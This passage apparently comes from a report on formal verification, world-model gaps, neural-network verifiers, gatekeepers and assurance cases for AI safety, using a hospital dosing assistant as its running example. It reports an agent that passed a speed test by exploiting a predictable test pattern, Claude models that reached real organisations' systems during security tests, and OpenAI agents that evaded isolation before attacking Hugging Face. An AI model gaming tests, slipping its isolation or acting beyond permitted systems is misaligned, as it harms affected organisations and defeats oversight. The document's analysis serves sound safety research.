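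Another participant in the exchange objected to the example of bridges, arguing that design rules work because engineers want the bridge to stand. An engineer who wanted it to collapse could probably follow every rule and still succeed by finding gaps in the rules. An AI system that searches through millions of designs might find those gaps without wanting the bridge to collapse. Omohundro himself described a similar weakness in computer chips, called Rowhammer. By repeatedly reading the same memory cells, an attacker can change the contents of neighbouring cells, which is impossible in the digital model that programmers rely on.

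### The model gap

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "model gap" for the difference between the environment developers assume and the one in which their software runs. In one of its examples, an AI agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test. But the test values followed a predictable pattern, and the new version saved only the pattern's starting number and recalculated the values when needed, so it would have lost any real customer's data. The developers' requirements were also incomplete, because nobody had thought to write that a store must keep what people put in it.

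An AI agent can also be wrong about its own surroundings. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. According to Krentsel and colleagues, the models were told they had no internet access, but a partner had misconfigured the test environment. In three of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, the models reached real systems and treated them as part of the exercise. Their reasoning could have been valid, given the premise that they could not reach anything outside the exercise.

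Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open and changing world, nobody can certify that the model gap is closed. That would require knowing what the model leaves out, which can't be discovered by reasoning within the model. Developers can add more detail, but the same question arises about the larger model. They can test in the real world instead, but some conditions, such as a large power cut, are too expensive or dangerous to create, and others don't exist yet. The software may even change the conditions it operates in. For example, drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars.

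The gap between a formal model and the real world can close when people agree on a narrow property in a fixed setting. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers and keeps the last eight bits of the result. A model can include all 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, which is enough to establish whether the circuit's logic adds correctly, but not whether a real chip does so when it overheats. Formal mathematics is an even better case, because the formal system doesn't have to match anything outside itself. The gap also narrows, but does not close, for digital hardware with precisely defined inputs and states, and for robots when developers can learn an accurate model of the surroundings from data, although that model, like any other, must be checked against reality.

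A proof can show that the dosing assistant stays within the limit per kilogram of recorded weight, just as a proof can show that the adder adds correctly. But keeping doses within the limit for a patient's actual weight also requires someone to keep checking the scales and the nurses' entries.

Such checks can be hard to repeat and unreliable. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents that write programs for robots, laboratories and industrial machines. Ordinary software usually comes with tests that are easy to repeat, but a robot has to attempt the task again each time. Developers therefore often use a simulator, but researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes there also works on the real robot. Judging whether a robot has succeeded is also difficult. In one comparison of 13 AI systems that do this from images, the best had a balanced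 accuracy of 77%.

### Whether written reasoning carries over to new problems

When a language model reasons in ordinary words, researchers usually have no list of assumptions under which its reasoning is reliable. They have to test how well it handles problems unlike those in its training data.

Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch on an artificial task, so that they knew exactly what the models had seen. Each problem consists of a short string of letters and a sequence of operations. One operation, "replace", exchanges each letter for the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other, "move", puts the first letter at the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The model writes out the intermediate string and then the answer. It made no mistakes on combinations from its training data, but new combinations had strange results:

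| Combinations in training | New combination | Correct steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| replace + replace, replace + move, move + replace | move + move | 100% | 0.01% |
| replace + move | move + replace | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, the model wrote correct steps but gave the wrong answer. In the second, it wrote the steps in the order it had learned, and the answer was right only because the order does not affect the result. In both cases, an auditor could misjudge the answer by relying on the steps. When new problems used an operation absent from its training data, the model got none completely right. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to make four.

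These failures were easy to repair, since the models quickly learned a new combination when it made up only about 15 of every 100,000 additional training examples. The experiment may also exaggerate the problem, because training on three combinations of two operations does little to make a model learn a general rule for combining them. Zhao and colleagues found similar patterns when they further trained two ordinary language models, with 8 and 14 billion weights. They acknowledge that their task lacks the richness of real language, and that nobody outside the companies knows what data commercial models were trained on.

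According to a later theoretical paper, *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026), written steps should help when they turn a question into ones that resemble the training data. For example, a model that has only seen weights in kilograms may do badly with a child's weight given in pounds. If it first writes that 44 pounds is 20 kg, the rest of the problem is familiar. But it has to know that the number is in pounds, and the nurse's record doesn't give the unit.

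In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) study models that have learned each step of a task but have never seen the steps together. They prove that the error on the whole task is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on the steps, and that the constant doesn't depend on the number of steps. If we ignore the constant, a chain of 20 steps with an error rate of 0.1% each fails at most 2% of the time. In their experiments, on an artificial task and on school mathematics problems, models trained on short chains of written steps could solve longer ones, while models trained without written steps could not. This depended on each step including the current state of the calculation.

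Liang and colleagues also extend the bound to cases where the steps themselves are unfamiliar. They add a penalty for each step, which measures how much the error could differ between training and use. If the shift adds one percentage point to each of the 20 steps, the limit rises from 2% to 22%. This may also help explain Zhao and colleagues' results. Their models had been trained on "move", but never in a problem that required it twice, so a familiar operation appeared in an unfamiliar context.

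The best evidence that current models can handle novelty comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test by the ARC Prize Foundation. It puts a model into small game-like environments without instructions, and the model must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve every environment. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard software. Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing long contexts.

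Progress this fast makes it hard to argue that language models can only repeat patterns from their training data, and Zhao and colleagues' small models are a poor guide to what Astra can do. But this doesn't show that Astra would be safe on a ward. Developers can practise on the environments the foundation has published, and the hidden ones belong to the same family. A model can also learn a game's rules by making wrong moves, but an assistant can't learn dosing rules by trying out doses on a newborn. The 37-point difference between two scores for the same model also suggests that its performance depends heavily on the software around it.

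### Remedies and what they assume

Developers can make a world model conservative by including more possibilities than they expect to meet. Suppose the hospital's engineers assume that any recorded weight might be in pounds. The real weight in kilograms could then be as little as the recorded number divided by 2.2, so the assistant can allow at most about 27 mg per recorded kilogram. For the child of 44 pounds, this gives a limit of 1,188 mg, which is safe. But a 20 kg child whose weight is recorded correctly can now have only 540 mg, so the assistant refuses the doctor's ordinary order of 1,000 mg.

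A conservative model protects patients only if the possibilities it covers include the true one, so someone must first consider that a weight might have been entered in pounds. The hospital then has less drastic options than halving everyone's medicine. It could buy a scale that works only in kilograms and sends the weight directly to the record. This is Omohundro's approach of redesigning part of the world to fit a model that is easy to verify.

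The assistant could also look for unfamiliar inputs and pass them to a person. Krentsel and colleagues suggest that an agent that has processed thousands of refunds below 100 dollars should ask someone before its first refund of more than 1,000. On the ward, a detector that checked only weight would miss the 44-pound child, because many older children weigh 44 kg. One that compared weight with age would flag 44 kg as very unusual for a six-year-old. This approach therefore works only if unfamiliar cases differ from familiar ones in something the detector measures, and if staff still take alarms seriously after many false ones.

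A neural network trained to recognize normal inputs can mistake unfamiliar ones for normal. In 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained networks on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The networks then assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to the training photographs.

An alarm is useful only if there is something safe to do next. Since the 1990s, engineers have used a design called Simplex, in which a complicated controller normally runs the system and a simpler, verified controller takes over if a monitor detects that the system is too close to danger. The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still prevent harm. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop, or 90 metres if the monitor takes half a second to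 react. The simple controller also has a world model, although it is shorter and easier to check. If engineers verified that controller only for dry roads, and a wet road makes the brakes half as effective, the car needs 165 metres to stop and will hit an obstacle 100 metres away.

The obvious fallback on the ward, holding the order and calling a pharmacist, works only if a pharmacist is available at three in the morning and the child can safely wait.

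Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that a system's output will stay the same for every input within a certain distance, called the certified radius, of the original input. One method, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in 2019, has a network classify many copies of an image with random noise added, and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer has a probability of at least *p*, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.25 and *p* = 97.7%, the radius is 0.5. In their tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method certified correct answers at that radius for 49% of the test images.

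The dosing assistant approves 1,000 mg for any recorded weight of at least 16.7 kg, so its approval for a child recorded at 20 kg has a radius of 3.3 kg, which covers ordinary scale errors. But its wrong approval of 2,400 mg for the child recorded at 44 kg holds for any weight down to 40 kg, a radius of 4 kg. By this measure, the dangerous decision is more robust than the safe one. The certificate establishes that nearby inputs get the same answer, but treating this as robustness assumes that they should. That assumption is reasonable for a little noise in a photograph, but changing "kg" to "lb" in a medical note alters only two letters and should change the decision. Peer and Stabinger report that their insurance system, ATA, is more stable under small changes of input than a language model alone. It can still be consistently wrong about a fact.

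All four remedies depend on someone anticipating, at least in outline, what might go wrong. Krentsel and colleagues therefore recommend that developers write down each important assumption, have a program monitor it during use, and decide in advance what will happen if that assumption fails. They also recommend exposing people to a new system gradually. The hospital could first compare the assistant's decisions with the pharmacists' without acting on the assistant's, then use it on one ward, and extend it only if the results are good. The comparison could reveal the newborn problem before any newborn received a dose, if the trial included newborns and the pharmacists knew about the age limit.

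Monitors that developers derive from their own list of assumptions will miss whatever the list omits, so Krentsel and colleagues want operators to add measurements from an independent source. The hospital could test a sample of children for the level of medicine in their blood. High levels would show that the doses for both the 44-pound child and the newborn were wrong, even if nobody had thought about pounds or age, but only after the children had received the medicine.

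## Whether verification can reach large-scale AI systems

A dosing assistant is easy to check because its rule fits on one line and depends on two numbers. The scale premise is that developers can do something comparable for leading AI systems, which have billions of weights and respond to almost any request. Engineers could try to prove something about the network itself, about the software it writes, or about a gate, meaning a small component that approves or rejects what the network proposes.

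| Target | What a proof can cover | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The network | Its output for every input in a stated set | All other inputs |
| Software the network writes | Every run of that program, under stated assumptions | Whatever else the network does |
| A gate | Every action that passes through it | Actions that bypass it, and whether the proposals are any good |

All three kinds of proof also depend on the specification, and on a world model if the property concerns the world outside the computer.

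### What verifiers prove about networks

Researchers have held a yearly competition for programs that verify neural networks since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 such programs did on 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a trained network, a set of allowed inputs, a condition on the output and a time limit. For an image classifier and a photograph *x*, a typical condition is:

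for every image *x*′ in which each colour value differs from that in *x* by at most 1/255, the network gives *x*′ the same label as *x*.

The verifier must either prove this or find an image that breaks it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are some of its results:

| Network's task | Weights | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
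| Keep a controlled machine in a safe state | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Classify sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Advise aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classify small images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classify photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The aircraft networks are a good measure of progress. When researchers first verified them, some problems took days and others never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

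Although the network in the last row has 138 million weights, the proofs about it cover only slight changes to particular photographs. The safety problems in the first row cover every state the machine can be in, but those networks have at most six inputs.

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify. Those in the competition have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Their designers made them small so that verifiers might be able to handle them. Steerling-8B, the language model with a library of readable concepts, has about 100,000 times as many weights as they do.

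One verifier, ACT, claimed to have proved all 200 transformer problems, including the 77 that the winner couldn't solve. ACT may have found a better method, but the organisers penalised it for ten answers on other networks. A false claim of proof on the transformer problems would probably go unnoticed, because their designers had removed most of the problems with counterexamples. The competition doesn't require proofs that a separate checker can confirm, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Until it does, anyone who relies on such a result has to trust a complicated program, which the checking premise was supposed to avoid. In the main track, eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, including the winner, which gave one.

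Many verifiers also model a network as using exact real numbers, but computers round them. An input very close to the boundary between two labels can therefore get a different label depending on the software that runs the network. The organisers fixed the software version to make their own judgements repeatable, but they acknowledge that this doesn't settle such cases for other versions.

### Why the cost grows

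Most of these networks consist largely of neurons that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Suppose a tiny network has two such neurons and takes a number *x* between −1 and 1. One neuron receives *x*, the other receives −*x*, and the network adds their outputs. An engineer wants to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5.

1. The verifier works out limits for each neuron separately. Each output lies between 0 and 1.
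2. It adds the limits, which gives a sum of at most 2. This is true but not good enough.
3. It splits the problem in two. If *x* is positive, the second neuron outputs 0, so the sum is at most 1. If *x* is negative, the first neuron outputs 0, and the sum is again at most 1.
4. Both limits are below 1.5, so the property holds.

The limits in step 1 were too loose because they ignored that the two neurons can't both be active. Splitting solves this, but each neuron that needs a split can double the number of cases. With 300 neurons, as in each aircraft network, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Good verifiers avoid most splits by calculating tighter limits, and when the set of inputs is small, most neurons stay on one side of zero, so they don't need splitting. Transformers also multiply their internal numbers together, which makes tight limits harder to calculate.

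In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying this type of network is NP-complete. A verifier that was always fast could therefore be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution. This result concerns the worst case, and developers can train networks to be easier to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN still failed to solve 2,994 of 60,000 problems on six networks trained this way.

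It is also unclear what to prove about a language model. The competition's sentence problems come from two datasets, one on medical questions and one on whether a chatbot admits that it isn't human. A language model turns each sentence and several rewordings of it into lists of 30 numbers. The verifier then checks whether a small network gives the same label to every point in the smallest box that contains those lists. But some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may be harmless. The box may also leave out other rewordings, in which case a proof may not cover a sentence that somebody will type.

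### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that people often cite against verification. It concerns what programs do, not how they are written. If some programs have a given property of this kind and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether that program has it.

The dosing assistant shows why. Suppose somebody claims to have a program that can always tell whether an assistant will ever approve an overdose.

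1. Take any program *H*, and write an assistant that first runs *H* and then approves every order.
2. If *H* eventually stops, this assistant will approve overdoses.
3. If *H* runs forever, the assistant never gets as far as approving anything, so it never approves an overdose.
4. The claimed program would therefore reveal whether *H* stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always do this.

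The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it allows proofs about particular programs, so it may still be possible to verify an AI system. For example, it is easy to prove the correctness of an assistant that approves an order if *d* ≤ 60 × *w* and refuses it otherwise. Engineers can write programs in a form that makes proofs possible and reject any that come without a proof, as Necula's receiving computer does.

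The theorem doesn't prevent verification of a network that processes one image of fixed size, because there are finitely many possible images and a computer could in principle try them all. In practice, there are far too many to try. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits.

### Extracting the learned algorithm

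If a network is too hard to verify, developers might replace it with something easier. The physicist Max Tegmark proposes this in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. Machine learning is good at discovering how to do a task, he argues, but nobody has to use the network to carry it out afterwards. His proposal has three steps:

1. Developers train a network to do the task.
2. An automated tool studies the network, works out the algorithm it has learned and rewrites it as ordinary code.
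3. A prover shows that the code meets its specification.

Tegmark and Ziming Liu tried this with adding binary numbers. They trained a network on examples until it added perfectly. Their tool then produced a Python program that adds digit by digit, carrying when necessary. They translated the program into Dafny, a language for verified programs, and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data.

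To add 6 and 7, which are 110 and 111 in binary, the algorithm starts from the right. It writes 1, then writes 0 and carries 1, then writes 1 and carries 1, and finally writes the last 1. The result is 1101, or 13. A proof can use an equation that stays true throughout. After *k* digits, let *A* and *B* be the parts of the two numbers read so far, *S* the part of the answer written so far and *c* the carry. Then:

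*S* + 2ᵏ × *c* = *A* + *B*

The equation holds at the start, when everything is zero, and it still holds after each further digit. It therefore holds for numbers of any length, which no amount of testing could establish.

The proof is about the extracted code rather than the network, which is sufficient if the code is what runs. If the tool misunderstands the network, the code may be less capable, but a proof about it is still valid. In 2024, Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues tried the extraction on 62 small algorithmic tasks and recovered working programs for 32.

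Extraction is much harder to imagine for the skills that make language models useful. Addition has an exact specification, but nobody has one for judging from a doctor's note whether a child might be allergic to a medicine. Tegmark expects that most of a large model's weights store facts, and that researchers could separate these from the small part that contains the algorithms. If they succeed, the facts will still need checking, because a verified dosing algorithm that looks up the wrong limit will calculate the wrong dose.

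### Verifying software with AI

The most impressive results of 2026 concern ordinary software. In October, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in verifying programs, used Claude to prove safety properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that many other programs use. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes the method, which starts from tests that the libraries already had:

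1. A fuzz test feeds a library large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash.
2. Claude turned each test into a specification. Where the test tries many inputs, the specification covers all of them that meet certain conditions.
3. Claude wrote a proof that the library's compiled code meets the specification.
4. Rocq, the proof assistant, checked the proof.
5. When Claude found a bug, it could repair the program and write a new proof.

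The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where other programs call the libraries. They apply to the machine instructions for RISC-V, a type of processor, not to the source code that programmers write. The compiler therefore does not have to be trusted, because any mistake it made would appear in those instructions.

The work uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which testers had missed for years. One counter could fall below zero and make a decompression program write outside its permitted memory. A bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. The work also uncovered a security flaw in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

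The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average about 750,000 lines per entry point. By comparison, the 2005 formalisation of the four-colour theorem, a landmark in its day, was about 60,000 lines in total (*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, 2026). Nobody is going to read 180 million lines, so confidence in the result depends on the specifications and on Rocq, whose kernel has had bugs.

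The specifications are modest, and a decoder that never crashes may still return the wrong picture. According to РБК-Украина, Anthropic itself stresses that verified software isn't free of bugs, and that each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions stated in its proof. The programs had to be single-threaded (doing one thing at a time), and they ran in a modelled Linux environment. Most phones and servers use other processors, so the proofs don't directly cover the versions most people run.

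Human programmers wrote most of this code, but the same method would work on code that a model writes. A proof would then show that the program is safe in the stated respects, regardless of the model's skill or goals. It wouldn't show that the model itself is safe, because a model that writes a flawless image decoder could still help somebody plan a crime.

It also matters whether engineers verify the real program or a simplified model of it. Category Labs, a blockchain developer, describes doing both in *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*. It found that a proof about a simplified model can miss bugs where the C++ code departs from that model. In another part of the system, a proof about the code itself exposed a fault that an ordinary review by Claude had missed. This is the company's own account, but it supports Anthropic's decision to work on compiled code.

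### Cheap proofs and scarce specifications

The effort needed to write formal proofs has fallen fast. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London and many volunteers began to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and expected it to take years. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents finished the formalisation in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, with only occasional instructions from a researcher, such as which theorem to prove next. The agents produced about six billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models generate.

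Using more agents was not enough, because in early attempts they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded once they had a shared map of which theorems depended on which others. The same method might help with large software projects, which also have many interdependent parts.

Fermat's theorem was a favourable case for verification, because Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995 and Lean's mathematical library already contained the statement. Most software has no comparable statement of what to prove. New York Times reporter Cade Metz, who writes about start-ups that want to verify the world's programs, points out that somebody must first specify how a program should behave. Even then, designers can't foresee everything that will happen once people use it.

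An Anthropic experiment gives some idea of how much the specification matters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known logic bugs, cases in which a program breaks a rule it should follow. In one method, the model attempted an informal proof that the code was correct. Given the same code, it found eight of the bugs when it had to work out the rule from the code and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. Part of the gain probably came from the hint about where to look, since the researchers supplied the rule that the bug broke.

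Models are also getting better at writing specifications. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested Claude on CLEVER, a collection of programming problems. They judged its specifications arguably valid for 98.8% of the problems, and 81.3% also passed a stricter comparison with CLEVER's own specifications. But each CLEVER problem comes with a description of what the program should do. A hospital that wants to specify safe care for children has no such description, and people may disagree about what safe care is.

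### A gate around an unverified network

A gate avoids the problem of the network's size. It checks a proposed action, so it can stay the same when developers replace a small network with one a thousand times larger. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, the British attempt to build "gatekeepers" for AI agents, is based on this idea. In its original design, a gatekeeper for an electricity grid would work roughly as follows:

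1. Experts, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the grid and state how much risk is acceptable.
2. An AI system proposes a way to run the grid, with a proof that it keeps within that risk according to the model.
3. A checker confirms the proof, and nothing reaches the grid without its approval.
4. A monitor compares the real grid with the model, and a simpler backup takes over if they diverge.

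Suppose the grid's power stations have a capacity of 34 gigawatts, demand in the next hour will be between 28 and 31, and the largest station supplies 1.4. The specification is that supply must meet demand even if that station fails. An AI agent proposes to save money by shutting down two gigawatts. That leaves 32, or 30.6 after a failure, so the gatekeeper rejects the plan. If the agent proposes to shut down one gigawatt instead, 31.6 remains after a failure, and the gatekeeper approves. Neither check depends on how the agent arrived at the plan.

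The gatekeeper's approval is only as reliable as its model. If a cold evening pushes demand to 33.5 gigawatts, the approved plan will cause a blackout because it leaves only 33 gigawatts of capacity. The AI system must also be unable to act without the gatekeeper's approval. AI systems can get around such restrictions. OpenAI's agents, for example, were supposed to be isolated from one another but found a way to exchange messages before they attacked Hugging Face.

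The programme has produced less evidence about gatekeepers than originally planned. In 2025, Dalrymple shifted it from specialised AI for step 2 towards general mathematical tools. One need is a good way to track changes to specifications and world models. According to *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, a newsletter, Dalrymple's side wants to store specifications and models as structured data instead of plain text. This could help engineers see which proofs they must redo when someone corrects a model. As far as is publicly known, no gatekeeper from the programme yet runs a real grid, so there are no figures for how often one would reject useful plans or miss dangerous ones.

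A gate can also be a small network that engineers have verified. The team that designed the competition's sentence problems suggests using a verified classifier to screen messages before they reach a larger model. Such filters still need much improvement, since the winning verifier found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 problems.

### Hatfield-Dodds's objections

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at Anthropic speaking only for himself, argues against relying on formal verification and says its advocates promise too much. He still wants it to be part of a mixed approach to safety, and he maintains Hypothesis, a tool for testing Python programs that about a million developers use.

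He first objects that a network's weights are intractable. He says that even a small language model with a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools, and that proofs are irrelevant if they treat a computer's rounded numbers as real numbers. The 2026 competition supports his claim about size. He overstates the rounding problem, since a proof with a comfortable margin can still hold despite small errors, but he is right about inputs near a boundary.

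His second objection is to proofs about the physical world. Someone who proves that a system is safe according to a world model still has to show that the model matches reality, and he would rather they spent the time studying the threats directly. His main example is a proposal by Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that machines that make DNA should have to prove that each sequence is harmless to people. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" and quantum chemistry far beyond what is possible today.

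Tegmark would reply that AI will transform the search for proofs, and that people can trust the result because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. He mentions a proof checker of only 350 lines. The 2026 results support both points. But the objection remains, because making proofs easier to find doesn't reveal what a sequence does in the body. Easier proofs do help with Omohundro's narrower idea of a machine that makes only signed sequences, since Claude can probably help verify the software that checks the signatures.

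Hatfield-Dodds's third objection is to building verified tools instead of generally capable AI. He likes such tools, but thinks hand-written or extracted code won't match machine learning at the things machine learning does best, so companies will keep using neural networks for those. He also thinks tools end up as parts of agents. Suppose a program only answers the question "What dose would be best?" A hospital can write a short loop that asks this every hour and sends the answer to the medicine cabinet.

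The work on 123 libraries weakens the first half of this objection for ordinary software. Verification used to be too expensive for most companies, and a verified library can do the same job as an unverified one. The work doesn't address the rest of the objection, because nobody has extracted a competitive language model into code. A loop around a verified tool may also do harm that no proof about the tool rules out. To address competition, Tegmark would legally ban artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, much as the law bans medicines whose makers can't say how many patients will have side effects. That would remove the advantage of unsafe systems if every important country enforced it, but Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

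Hatfield-Dodds prefers property-based testing, in which a program generates many inputs and checks whether a general rule holds for each. For the dosing assistant, it might try a million combinations of weight and dose, including a weight of zero. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, which Hatfield-Dodds wrote with Maaz, DeVoe and others, describes an AI agent that infers such rules from code and tests them. The agent found bugs in widely used packages such as NumPy and Pandas. Property-based testing takes much less work than proof and needs no complete specification. But no number of tests covers every input, and random inputs seldom reach bugs like the one that needed a 64-megabyte image.

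### What readable and provable networks cost

If safer designs are much less capable, companies will be reluctant to use them. Researchers have measured the loss of capability in a few cases, all with networks far smaller than the leading ones.

Steerling-8B is the most encouraging example, though it is only partly readable. Its developers report that it performs within roughly 10% of similar-sized models, and part of that gap may come from less training rather than from the readable design. Networks with most of their weights at zero have much simpler internal circuits, but the OpenAI researchers who built them estimated that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary networks of similar ability.

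Training a network to be easy to verify also tends to make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of networks that sort small images into ten classes, a task on which ordinary networks get more than 95% right. When trained for changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value, the standard version gets 83.5% right, and the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% of its answers were both right and stable. For changes of up to 8/255, those figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%. A wider version of the first network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the images instead of 6.6%.

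A gate doesn't change the network's abilities, but it makes the system refuse some ordinary requests, such as the order that the assistant turned down once it allowed for weights in pounds. Better measurements of the world can reduce these refusals without any change to the network.

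## What evidence would show that such a system deserves trust

A hospital considering buying the dosing assistant may have a proof about its arithmetic, test results, an auditor's report and six months of records from another ward. None of these is enough on its own, so somebody has to judge the evidence as a whole. Engineers in dangerous industries write this judgement down as an assurance case, or a safety case when the claim is about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The practice began in the nuclear industry in 1965. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain also required safety cases for offshore platforms.

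### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case has a main claim, an argument that divides it into smaller claims, evidence for each of these, and a record of the doubts that remain. For the ward, the main claim might be that the chance of the assistant causing an overdose in the coming year is below 1%. The argument could divide it like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
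| The assistant never approves more than 57 mg per recorded kilogram. | Machine-checked proof | The proof checker may have a bug. |
| 60 mg per real kilogram is safe for every patient on the ward. | Clinical studies, review by pharmacists | The studies left out newborns. |
| The cabinet dispenses exactly what the assistant approved. | Tests of the cabinet, audit of the logs | Staff can open the cabinet by hand. |
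| Recorded weights are at most 5% too high. | Calibration of the scales, records from daily use | Someone may set a scale to pounds. |

Proof is the right evidence for the claim in the top row because that claim covers every possible weight and dose. But the hospital couldn't learn whether its scales are accurate from a second proof, or whether the proof checker works from a year of perfect calibration.

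Each part of a system can seem safe by itself even if the parts could cause harm together. *Safety Cases* (2024) therefore recommends that developers first look for ways each part could cause harm by itself, and then for ways the parts could cause harm together. For example, a scale may keep the last weight in memory until someone steps on it, and an AI assistant may use whatever weight the scale sends. Both work as intended, but if a nurse enters an order before the next child is weighed, the assistant will use the previous child's weight.

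People who write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made tend to record few doubts. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was largely a box-ticking exercise. The people who produced it had assumed the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for 30 years.

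### Adding up the assumptions

Suppose the engineers have shown that the assistant can't cause an overdose as long as all four smaller claims are true. An overdose then requires at least one of them to be false, so:

P(overdose) ≤ P(checker fails) + P(specification fails) + P(record fails) + P(world model fails)

With invented values for one year on the ward, the sum is:

0.0001 + 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.0801

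The bound is about 8%, so the hospital can't yet claim that the chance is below 1%. Making the checker a hundred times more reliable would lower the bound only to 8.0001%, because a better checker can't make up for a scale that someone might set to pounds. Halving the chance that a recorded weight is too high would lower it to 5.51%. To get below 1%, the engineers would have to bring each of the last three terms down to about 0.3%.

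The four failures don't have to be independent. The chance that at least one occurs is 0.0784 if they are, and 0.05 if they overlap as much as possible. The actual chance of an overdose may be much lower, since a wrong weight does no harm when the doctor orders a small dose, but the hospital needs evidence before it can claim a lower chance.

The bound also holds only if the list is complete. If parents sometimes give their children the same medicine from home, a child can get an overdose even though all four claims are true. Engineers can add a term for whatever they have overlooked, but its value will be a guess. The value for the specification is also partly a guess, though they could base it on how often pharmacists have had to correct similar rules.

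### How much a clean record proves

Some of these values can come from counting. Suppose the assistant handles *n* orders without an overdose. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of such a run would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. This equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

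After 3,000 orders without an error, the hospital can be confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in a million would take about three million orders without an error, or 82 years of orders on a ward with 100 a day. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock did a similar calculation for self-driving cars and found that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as American drivers.

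The rule assumes that the trials are independent and representative. If the 3,000 orders were for the same 30 children, they provide much less information than 3,000 orders for different children. If none of the patients was a newborn, the orders don't support any conclusion about newborns. The system also has to stay the same, so a developer that replaces its model every few months can't assume that the old model's clean record applies to the new one.

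An assurance case can make this problem smaller by dividing it up. Engineers have already proved the arithmetic correct, so the hospital can check its scales against known weights instead of testing three million orders. It might finish 3,000 such checks in only a few weeks.

### What red-teaming can prove

Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes it as effective at finding weaknesses, but warns that red teams sometimes miss them and that testing is particularly hard when several agents interact. AI companies often report that a red team found few harmful answers or none. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much evidence such a result provides.

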